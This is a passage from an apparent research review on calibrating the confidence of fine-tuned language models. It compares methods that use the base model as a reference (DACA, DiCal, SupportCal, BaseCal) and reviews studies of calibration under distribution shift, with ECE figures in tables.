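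Merging also depends on a well-calibrated base model. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tried it on six models trained on their own correct solutions to mathematics problems. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to "yes" when judging its own answer. The base Llama-3-8B already had an ECE of 0.496, compared with 0.494 after training and 0.492 after merging. Training added much error only in Qwen-3-4B, where it raised ECE from 0.093 to 0.273, and merging lowered it to just 0.240.

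### The base model as a reference for confidence

Several recent methods keep the tuned model and use the base model only to correct the tuned model's confidence, much as SaLS and ZAEC use zero-shot CLIP. None of these recent methods needs labelled questions.

The simplest method fits a temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. This goes wrong when the two models choose different answers. If the base model gives A a probability of 0.8 on a question with two options and the tuned model chooses B, no temperature can change that choice. The closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives both options a probability of 0.5. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits the temperature only on questions where the models agree, a method known as DACA.

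DACA discards many questions, which two newer methods put to use. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present one of these methods, DiCal, in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*; the paper's first version calls it Dual-Align. DiCal compares the base and post-trained models layer by layer. When they agree on an answer, their intermediate predictions are similar and mainly their final confidence differs. When they disagree, their predictions diverge at a particular layer. For these questions, DiCal measures how evenly support for the chosen answer is spread over the later layers, and looks for a temperature that brings this measure close to the base model's.

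| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, DACA | ECE, DiCal | ECE, temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

The second method, *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), weights each question on which the base and tuned models disagree. It starts with the probability the base model gives the tuned model's answer, divided by the probability it gives its own. For example, probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45 give a ratio of 0.89, so the question gets a large weight, while 0.10 and 0.80 give a ratio of only 0.125. SupportCal then multiplies this ratio by the average ratio from other base models of similar size. On medical exam questions, the average ECE of 12 tuned models was 0.051 with SupportCal and 0.067 with DACA. For Gemma-3-4B, the ECE was 0.504 uncorrected, 0.092 with DACA and 0.029 with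 SupportCal.

All three methods correct multiple-choice answers. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, deal with answers in free text. The tuned model writes an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a question $x$, and the base model then reads it and supplies the confidence:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}\bigl(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\bigr).$$

This requires running a second model on every answer. A version that takes less compute trains a linear map from the tuned model's last hidden layer to the base model's, and needs only the base model's output layer.

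For the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the full version reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it reduced ECE only from 0.453 to 0.246, while fitting a temperature with labels reduced it to 0.046. The base model is evidently a much better guide on some questions than on others. Using it as a guide can also set confidence too low where tuning has made the model more accurate. In the experiments of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tuning and the chat template raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 62.8% to 69.1%, so some increase in confidence was justified.

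### Which studies test shifted text

The language-model studies fall into two groups that hardly overlap:

| Study | Comparison with the same model before tuning | Deliberate shift from the tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Desai and Durrett | No | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Only on masked words | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues (EUA-Cal) | No | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Yes | No |
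| Xie, Liu and Yao | Yes, with an already tuned model | No |
| Tan and colleagues (BaseCal) | Yes | No |
| DACA, DiCal and SupportCal | Yes | No |

Distribution shift is hard to define for instruction-tuned models because their training covers a huge range of requests and outsiders often can't see the data. MMLU-Pro may resemble some of that data closely or not at all. Gemma-3-12B's ECE of 0.53 therefore shows that it is badly overconfident on these questions, but not whether its overconfidence gets worse as questions differ more from its training data.

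In the most recent test with a known shift, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the easy ARC questions. With standard fine-tuning, its ECE was 0.065 on the easy test questions and between 0.067 and 0.254 on the three shifted sets (SciQ, the hard ARC questions and CommonsenseQA). If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four sets, while its accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%.

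Little of this error depended on the shift. Fine-tuning the model on the hard ARC questions themselves still gave an ECE of 0.172 on that set, compared with 0.183 after training on the easy ones. For SciQ the two figures were 0.064 and 0.067. Difficulty seems to have mattered more than unfamiliarity, at least between question sets as similar as these. Checks on in-distribution data could still mislead, because label smoothing reduced ECE on the easy questions from 0.065 to 0.038 but left it at 0.187 on the hard ones.

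The experiment lacks figures for Llama3-8B before fine-tuning. These would be easy to obtain and would show whether fine-tuning on one set of questions harms calibration on other questions as much as fine-tuning CLIP on photographs harms its calibration on sketches.
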